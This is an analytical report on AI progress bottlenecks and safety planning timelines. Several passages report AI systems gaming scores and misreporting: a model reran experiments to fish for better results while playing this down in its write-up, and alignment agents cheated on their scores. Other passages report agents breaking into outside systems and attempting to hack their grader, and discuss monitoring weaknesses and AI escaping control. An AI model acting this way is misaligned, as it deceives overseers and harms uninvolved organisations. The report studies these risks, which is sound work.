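Epoch AI describes chip supply as another possible shared cause of a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, partly because other organisations held most of the chips. Once the leading companies use most of the supply, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production. Their models' improvement and their revenue growth could then slow together.

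One limit can also make another less likely. For example, a chip shortage slows the growth of training runs, so the supply of text lasts longer. If no two of the three limits could occur together, the chance of avoiding all three would be only 40%. A forecaster should therefore list the main shared causes, estimate the probability of each limit with and without each cause, and average the results, weighted by how likely each case is.

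### When one input can replace another

Other inputs can sometimes replace the scarcest one, so it is another common error to assume that the scarcest input always determines the rate of progress. Extra left shoes are useless without right ones, but a cook who runs short of butter can often use oil.

Economists describe the range between these cases with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research, it can be written as:

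output = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the computation available for experiments, L is research labour by people and AI, and γ is the weight on computation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

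The table shows what extra labour achieves when computation stays fixed and γ is 0.5:

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (like shoes) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

Even unlimited labour can at most double output when σ = 0.5, but when σ = 2, enough AI labour can almost entirely make up for a shortage of chips.

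Tadepalli uses a model with σ = 1 and exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computation. In that model, if the growth of research computation fell from 2.6-fold to 1.4-fold a year, labour would have to grow an extra 1.66-fold a year to make up the loss. AI could plausibly supply that for a few years. If σ is well below 1, no amount of labour would be enough for long.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

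Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies' use of computation and labor changed with prices. If computation gets cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using much more of it per employee, computation and labor are probably substitutes.

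That model gave σ = 2.58, which makes computation and labour strong substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a model that counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs, which gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more experiments would be useless without more labour, and vice versa.

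A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support both answers. Its staff stays the same size while wages double and computation becomes ten times cheaper. The amount of computation it uses for research and the size of its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold.

- Computation has become 20 times cheaper relative to wages, and the company uses 1,000 times as much per person. That implies a σ of about 2.3.
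- A full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many per person as before, which implies a σ of 0.

Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated chip prices another way.

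Which model is better depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full size. Epoch AI points to evidence that much of measured progress in algorithms may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. Researchers could easily miss such changes in small tests, which favours the second model.

But full-size experiments have become more affordable than they are in that model. At the earlier estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a third of Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for nearly 50 such runs. A shortage of experiments is therefore more likely to slow research gradually than to stop it, so a σ somewhat below 1 is a reasonable working assumption.

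### When research could feed on itself

Whitfill and Wu use σ to ask whether AI that does AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next. They imagine AI that can fully replace human researchers, with the number of chips held fixed:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research output from the constant-elasticity formula, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ allows for duplicated effort. The condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

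| σ | Condition | Left side if φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosive |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, not explosive |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, not explosive |

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, even a fixed team of people would eventually produce explosive progress without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

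Progress can still speed up a great deal without becoming explosive in this sense. Bottlenecks other than computation for experiments could also limit it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data, and the computation used for training and for running agents as separate bottlenecks.

### Can AI do the research?

AI already does well when an experiment produces a clear score. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline. The search also cut the time for a small pretraining run from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the models' ideas usually stopped improving early in the search. Rewarding a model for good experimental results raised the average quality of its ideas but not the quality of its best ones, because the model settled on simple changes.

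In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper neither model had seen. In the researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

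Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. If luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will beat the average by about 1.9 points even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. People would therefore have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

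Newer models that probably knew the human paper from their training data did better but still didn't match it. This suggests that carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them, can be a bottleneck.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results.

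The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so extra money for tokens would have done little for these projects. Poor research judgement was a much more likely limit. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers produced similar failures. The sample is tiny, though, and the graders knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. All three models are also older than the best ones of November 2026.

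### Why research has sped up anyway

These failures seem hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

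Tadepalli objects that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Counting those chips separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. This way of counting is more useful for predicting the effect of a chip shortage, because AI can't produce that part of the gain without the chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace:

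1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times. But the squaring depends on σ. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast without more computation for experiments.

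As in laboratory science, the work that AI can't speed up or replace limits how much AI can increase researchers' output. If that work used to take a tenth of their time, their output can rise at most tenfold. AI can therefore speed up research greatly while remaining poor at judgement, if judgement takes up little of researchers' time.

The work left to humans could soon matter more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. As agents take over the easier work, tasks that are hard to automate fill more of the researchers' day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating tasks as complements and letting the share that only humans can do shrink as AI improves. If that share fell from 10% to 5%, the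 highest possible gain would double from 10 times to 20 times.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most likely, weak research judgement will remain the main limit in 2027, and computation for experiments will become the main limit between 2028 and 2031, when power and money may also be growing more slowly. This forecast is wrong if a leading company's rate of progress keeps doubling every year while its research computation grows less than 1.4-fold a year.

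### How far better algorithms could go

Physical limits would eventually end even explosive progress. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that before AI reaches these limits, there could be about 12 tenfold improvements from software, six from better chips and five from making more chips with energy captured on Earth.

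The software figure starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more. It then added four to ten orders of magnitude, based on Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how much better than a human brain a learning system could be.

Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the gap to human learning may be only two tenfold steps. That would leave 6 to 12 steps instead of 9 to 15. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, 6 to 12 steps would take 8 to 15 years, or 4 to 8 years if progress is twice as fast. Physical limits on software are therefore unlikely to matter before 2030, though improvements could become much harder to find long before then.

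### A forecast for each capability

Faster AI research can postpone a shortage of text or chips by getting more from each token and each FLOP, and it can shorten the wait for a lower price. It helps much less when cells take a week to grow or predictions take five years to score. It also means models reach task ceilings sooner, because a model that improves twice as fast reaches the best possible score in half the time.

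The dates below assume that AI research speeds up for another year or two and is then slowed by limits of its own. They show when each limit is likely to start slowing progress, except where the table is marked otherwise. The confidence figures are rough judgements of the chance that both the limit and the dates are right.

| Capability | Binding limit | Date range | Confidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
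| Still images that pass for photographs | Task ceiling | 2025–2027 | 85% | Viewers do no better than chance against several generations of models |
| New mathematical proofs | Computation per problem | 2029–2032 | 45% | The hardest proofs cost more each year |
| Code that passes tests | Computation for long tasks | 2029–2030 | 35% | Time horizons take longer to double |
| Code that maintainers accept | Reliable judgements of quality | 2027–2029 | 35% | Test scores rise but acceptance rates don't |
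| Hacking heavily searched software | Supply of findable flaws | 2027–2029 | 45% | New models find little in code that older ones searched |
| Laboratory science | Time and capacity for experiments | 2027–2030 | 70% | Untested hypotheses pile up while confirmed results grow slowly |
| Household robots | Varied, precise movement data | Now, easing in 2030–2035 | 60% | Sign of easing: robots in use collect more data than paid operators |
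| Daily weather forecasts | Chaos | 2035–2050 | 55% | Better measurements add less and less range |
| Persuasion in one conversation | Human attention and resistance | 2027–2030 | 50% | New models persuade no better than old ones given the same instructions |
| Predicting the next few months | Irreducible uncertainty | 2027–2030 | 55% | Successive models tie on fresh questions |
| Predicting the next decade | Slow feedback | Now, into the 2030s | 75% | Short-range accuracy improves but long-range accuracy doesn't |
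| Open-ended professional work | Trustworthy judgements | 2027–2031 | 45% | Automatic judges' scores rise faster than human judges' |
| AI research | Research judgement, then computation for experiments | Now, then 2028–2031 | 40% | Good ideas wait longer for chips |

A low figure doesn't mean that progress will probably continue unchecked. The remaining 65% for code that passes tests, for example, includes the chance of a slowdown before 2029, after 2030, or from a cause other than a lack of computation.

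### Do all capabilities rise together?

If one general ability drives every skill, separate forecasts may be unnecessary. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some support to this view because it summarizes each model's scores on many different benchmarks with a single number. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the pace of progress on both the index and METR's coding tasks roughly doubled at about the same time, in early 2024. A plausible reason is that the same pretraining, chips and algorithms contribute to nearly everything a model does.

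Models have also overcome some weaknesses quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

However, skills can rise together at very different speeds. Suppose one skill doubles every year and another every four years. After eight years, the first has improved 256-fold and the second fourfold, so the ratio between them has grown 64-fold. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation is still 1, and a single general factor would fit both exactly.

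Benchmarks also cover a biased sample of skills. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to include tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Tests that leave out folding laundry and running a five-year project can't show whether AI is improving at those skills as quickly as at others.

Tests outside the usual set give mixed results. The two models that led the index in November 2026 did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. In July, Mantell and Stewart described a complex board game in which AI struggled to learn from experience. Results on Slay the Spire suggest that such a weakness can disappear within months, but unlike a business plan, a game can be tried thousands of times a day.

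The general factor is therefore a good guide to how a new model will do on another test that a computer can score, but not to when a particular skill will run short of data or reach its ceiling. It is sensible to start by assuming that a skill will follow the general trend until there is evidence of a specific limit. A stronger test would compare models released in the same month, so that the passage of time couldn't make unrelated skills look connected.

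### How the dates compare with other forecasts

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) considers four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judges all of them plausible. Each scenario describes AI as a whole, but different capabilities could follow different scenarios. By 2030, AI may have stopped improving at faking photographs and be improving more slowly at laboratory science, while still improving fast at mathematical proofs. A general stall has become much less likely since the OECD published the scenarios in February.

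In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median expert date of 2050, assuming AI reaches that level this century, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

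The panel has underestimated how fast AI would improve at checkable tasks. In 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025). This happened in autumn 2026, and the forecast implied only about a 7% chance of it happening by then, if the probability is spread evenly over the years.

In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. METR estimated that spring that AI's time horizon at 50% success was five to eight times as long as its horizon at 80%. If that ratio still holds, the week-long 50% horizon of November 2026 corresponds to an 80% horizon of five to eight hours, and AI would reach eight hours by early 2027.

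The panel's later date for all occupations is easier to defend. If AI has a 95% chance of mastering each of 20 occupations by some date, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of mastering all 20. A milestone that requires every occupation also depends on the slowest skill, and open-ended judgement may be slow to improve.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects a less demanding milestone much sooner. He provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reports in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

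The dates in the table fit Erdil's forecast best. If they are right, AI could pass most experts at checkable work well before 2030 but would still be weak at judgement, long-range prediction and physical skill into the 2030s. If AI learns to judge research as well as it now writes code, several of those weaknesses could end years earlier, and Legg's date would be much more plausible.

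## Which safety problems become urgent, and in what order

The date on which a danger arrives doesn't settle when people should start preparing for it, because some defences take weeks and others take years. The rule for planning is:

latest start = date of danger − time the defence takes

The table applies the rule to two invented cases.

| Danger (illustrative) | Date of danger | Time the defence takes | Latest start |
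|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices fool a bank's telephone checks | early 2028 | 6 months, to change the checks | mid-2027 |
| Attackers take over the controls of old waterworks | early 2033 | 6 years, to replace the equipment | early 2027 |

The water companies have to start before the bank, although their danger comes five years later.

Planners don't know exactly when the danger will arrive, so they also have to choose how much risk of being late to accept. Suppose engineers see a 10% chance that attackers will be able to take over the waterworks by early 2033 and a 50% chance by early 2035. If the companies plan for 2035, they can wait until 2029 to start, but they have a 50% chance of being too late. Planning for 2033 cuts that chance to 10%. If being late would cost $1 billion, the earlier start saves $400 million on average, which justifies spending a good deal on it.

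Companies could instead wait for a warning sign before preparing a defence. This works only if somebody notices the sign early enough to finish the defence before the danger arrives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, 16 weeks after that date, which is about how long time horizons take to double on METR's recent trend.

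Some work can also start too early. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that the slowdown some people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Replacing old equipment or passing a law depends much less on having the latest model, and both are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as very slow.

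### Research that outgrows its reviewers

AI is improving faster at work a computer can score than at work that requires judgement, so it may soon produce far more research than anyone can check. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, includes both kinds of work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could fix safety problems that a computer can score. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip, read the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the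 agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed their own methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

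Models did much worse when they had to judge research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could choose the better of two proposals for safety research. The test has 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences after discussion. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with their choice 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

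Even the 60% may be partly luck. A model that guessed would match at least 55 of the 92 choices about 4% of the time. In a hypothetical test of 15 models that all guessed, there would be a 44% chance that at least one did that well. The gap between models and people is much too large to be luck, but it may not last. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

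A reliable score saves reviewers a lot of reading. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, and the scores showed which ones deserved attention. Without scores, if reviewing each method took four hours (an invented figure), one reviewer would need more than three working years. A developer in a hurry would probably let AI do the reviewing.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* how that could go wrong even if no AI tried to sabotage the work. Many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise, so people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors. If those errors leave a developer wrongly confident that its model is safe, the developer will release a model it could otherwise have held back.

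An optimist could reply that researchers should turn more alignment work into scored tasks. Early results are encouraging. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released.

But researchers can't write a test for a failure nobody has thought of. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If each test takes two days, an agent can try one idea in the time it could try 96 with half-hour tests. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Agents may also learn to game the scores. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping to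 score higher by chance.

Developers could be relying on automated safety research by 2027 or 2028, and good tests for long tasks will probably take a year or two to create. So people are needed now to write these tests, as are reviewers to assess what the tests can't score.

### Hacking arrives before laboratory skill and robots

AI is already good at attacking computers, but its skills in the physical world are years behind. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026).

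AI can do harm just by speeding up existing kinds of attack, because a defence that used to work can become too slow. Suppose attackers once took 40 days to turn a newly announced flaw into an attack, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix, so it is protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days every time someone announces a serious flaw. Installing fixes within a week would cut that to five days, and would take staff and planning but no new technology.

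Models have also broken into systems that nobody asked them to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of 481 million found no others as serious.

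OpenAI had a worse incident in July 2026. During a test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Amodei, they also attacked other targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. ABC News notes that some researchers consider it misleading to call such AI "rogue", since it was pursuing a goal that people had set. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but much less for a company whose systems the agents have entered.

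OpenAI says its later model GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own risk framework. If Amodei's dates are right, an organisation that needs 18 months to replace its obsolete servers should have started between September 2025 and March 2026.

Biological attacks are harder to carry out because they require laboratory work, and the 2025 trial with novices found no clear sign that AI helped them finish that work. The danger of biological attacks by untrained people is therefore probably further off than the danger from hacking. But the defences also take longer to build. A network to detect outbreaks early, or factories that can quickly make a new vaccine, takes many years. Under the start-date rule, this work may need to begin before some of the work on computer security.

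AI's weakness in the physical world also gives people some protection against AI. Power stations, chip factories and data centres need workers to operate and repair them, so an AI system that escaped human control would still depend on people who could stop helping it. This protection will weaken if robots improve in the early 2030s.

The protection from AI's lag in physical skills also has gaps already. Someone who wants to misuse biology can recruit trained people, and an AI system can pay or deceive people who don't know whom they are working for. Hackers can damage physical equipment through the software that controls it. According to ABC News, the misuse that Anthropic said it had blocked also included research that could have led to biological weapons, so the threat isn't hypothetical. The lag protects well against amateurs and against AI acting entirely alone, but much less against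 a skilled team that uses AI.

### Expensive at first, cheap later

A new capability is often too expensive for most people to use. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that if developers reach a new level of ability by using 100 times as much inference compute on every task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model, so its effect on the world starts much smaller. The first AI systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people, which would give governments and safety researchers a chance to study the systems before they had much effect.

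Prices would then fall. At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 will cost $1 after:

ln 1,000 / ln 13 ≈ 2.7 years

If the cost fell fivefold a year, the full drop would take 4.3 years. If work on a defence began when the capability first appeared, a defence that takes one year to build would be ready before the capability became cheap, but one that takes five years would not.

Ord describes how AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned to play well with much less computation per move. The program chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, running its neural network thousands of times. It then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the process. After 29 million games against itself, its playing strength was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. It is unclear whether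 language models can improve as much this way.

High prices also make stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) less attractive, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. Ord's first version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), concluded that inference scaling would make securing weights less important. The later report says it would make this "somewhat" less important, which is wiser, because a thief can keep the weights until prices fall.

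Ord also points out a serious exception, which is that someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions. A price of $1,000 per task would prevent millions of fraudulent phone calls, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group from asking 50 questions. A high price therefore delays mass misuse much more than rare, catastrophic misuse, so safeguards against catastrophic misuse have to be ready when the capability first appears.

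The delay could also disappear if companies use the extra computation to train better models instead of selling it to customers. Ord warns that a company's best model could then improve greatly without outsiders knowing, because European rules on powerful models mostly apply once a model is on the market. Governments would benefit from the early, expensive phase only if companies disclosed what their unreleased models can do.

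### Laws that count FLOP

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, along with company revenue, to decide which firms must meet its transparency requirements. These thresholds work only as long as dangerous abilities require at least that much computation.

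If training runs stop growing while methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below the thresholds. The table shows how much computation it would take to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, at two assumed rates of algorithmic progress.

| End of | Methods improve threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
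| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

An equally capable model would fall below the European threshold in early 2029 at the slower rate and in spring 2028 at the faster one. Most 2026 Claude models are already below California's threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model from 2024, is still above the European one.

Extra inference compute weakens the thresholds further. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation on each task. A user could afford that for a few important tasks.

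Ord nevertheless argues against abandoning the thresholds. The most capable models will probably still be among those that use the most computation, and extra thinking eventually stops helping. Small developers may also benefit less from new methods than the table assumes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods save a lot of computation in large training runs but little or none in small ones. In his made-up example, a method makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Where progress comes from such methods, small runs will catch up more slowly.

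Thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine first, but a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each time they would regulate more small companies. Testing models' abilities directly would be more accurate. The AI Act already lets the European Commission's AI Office designate a model based on its abilities, but Ord says SB 53 would not allow this.

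Measuring loss instead of FLOP would solve only part of the problem. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which each company would agree not to pass common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better pretraining methods, which a FLOP count misses, but it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still greatly increase its models' abilities.

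### Safe because it is weak

Tests of ability are also becoming less useful, which threatens the main argument that today's models are safe. A developer can show that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by showing that it isn't capable of causing one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, begins its case by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

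Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They placed less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

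The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated a similar risk "very low".

The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous stops working when testers can no longer rule out that it is strong enough. This usually happens before the model is that strong. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours (an invented threshold). The best model's estimated horizon is 40 hours, but the tests are imprecise enough that it could be 400. Horizons grow tenfold a year.

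- The estimate reaches 1,000 hours after log10(1,000/40) = 1.4 years, or about 17 months.
- The upper limit reaches 1,000 hours after log10(1,000/400) = 0.4 years, or about 5 months.

The argument therefore stops holding a year before the estimated date of the danger. With more precise tests, whose upper limit was only twice the estimate, it would hold for 13 months. If nearly all the tasks are too easy, the tests provide no upper limit, and the argument already no longer holds.

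By then the developer needs evidence that the model behaves well or that safeguards would stop it if it didn't. If that evidence takes 18 months to produce, the developer in this example is already 13 months late.

Testers can make the argument last longer by writing harder tests, as METR did in November 2026. But Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of their account of the results that capabilities were "getting harder to measure". More access to companies can also help. After the October review, METR used extensive private data to assess AI's effect on research at Anthropic. But it reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Better tests and access are worth having, but they may make the argument last only months longer, and it has to be replaced anyway.

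### The order of work

The table applies the start-date rule to these problems. The dates and defence times are rough judgements. Each range in the last column starts at the result for the earliest danger date and longest defence time, and ends at the result for the latest danger date and shortest defence time.

| Problem | Date of danger | Time the defence takes | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
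| AI helps people with little training misuse biology | 2028–2032 | 5–8 years | 2020–2027 |
| AI-assisted attacks on neglected computer systems | 2026 | 1–3 years | 2023–2025 |
| Legal thresholds miss leading models | 2026–2028 | 1–2 years | 2024–2027 |
| Tests can't show that models are too weak to be dangerous | 2027 | 1–2 years | 2025–2026 |
| Automated safety research outgrows its reviewers | 2027–2028 | 1–2 years | 2025–2027 |
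| The most expensive capabilities of 2026 become cheap | 2029 | 1–2 years | 2027–2028 |
| AI can run essential physical systems without people | 2033–2040 | about 5 years | 2028–2035 |

Biological defence comes first, even though the danger it guards against is probably years away and AI-assisted hacking has already begun. Where it is too late to complete a defence before the danger arrives, defenders should begin with measures that give partial protection quickly, such as installing security fixes faster. The only other way to make up lost time is to delay the danger.

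### Slowing down by choice or by shortage

A shortage of chips or electricity would delay some dangers without anyone having to agree to it, and no company could evade it. But it would also slow safety research, whereas a deliberate slowdown can move computation from capabilities research to safety research.

Larsen and Dean give an example in which a company cuts the share of its computation used for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The company gives most of the difference to customers and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. The table shows the estimated effect, using Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 for research computation and assuming that labour stays the same and that safety research depends on computation as much as capabilities research does.

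| Illustrative case | Speed of capabilities research | Speed of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 100% | 100% |
| Shortage halves all computation | 73% | 73% |
| Company moves computation as in the example | 58% | 158% |

The shortage gives safety researchers more time, but they stay just as far behind capabilities research. With the deliberate slowdown, safety research goes from matching the speed of capabilities research to being 2.7 times as fast.

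Amodei called for a slowdown of this kind in September 2026. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors, and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
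3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The idea had support before Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that developers might need to slow down, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to help set the pace. After the essay, Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators. The second step is harder, because companies that agree to slow down may need waivers from competition law.

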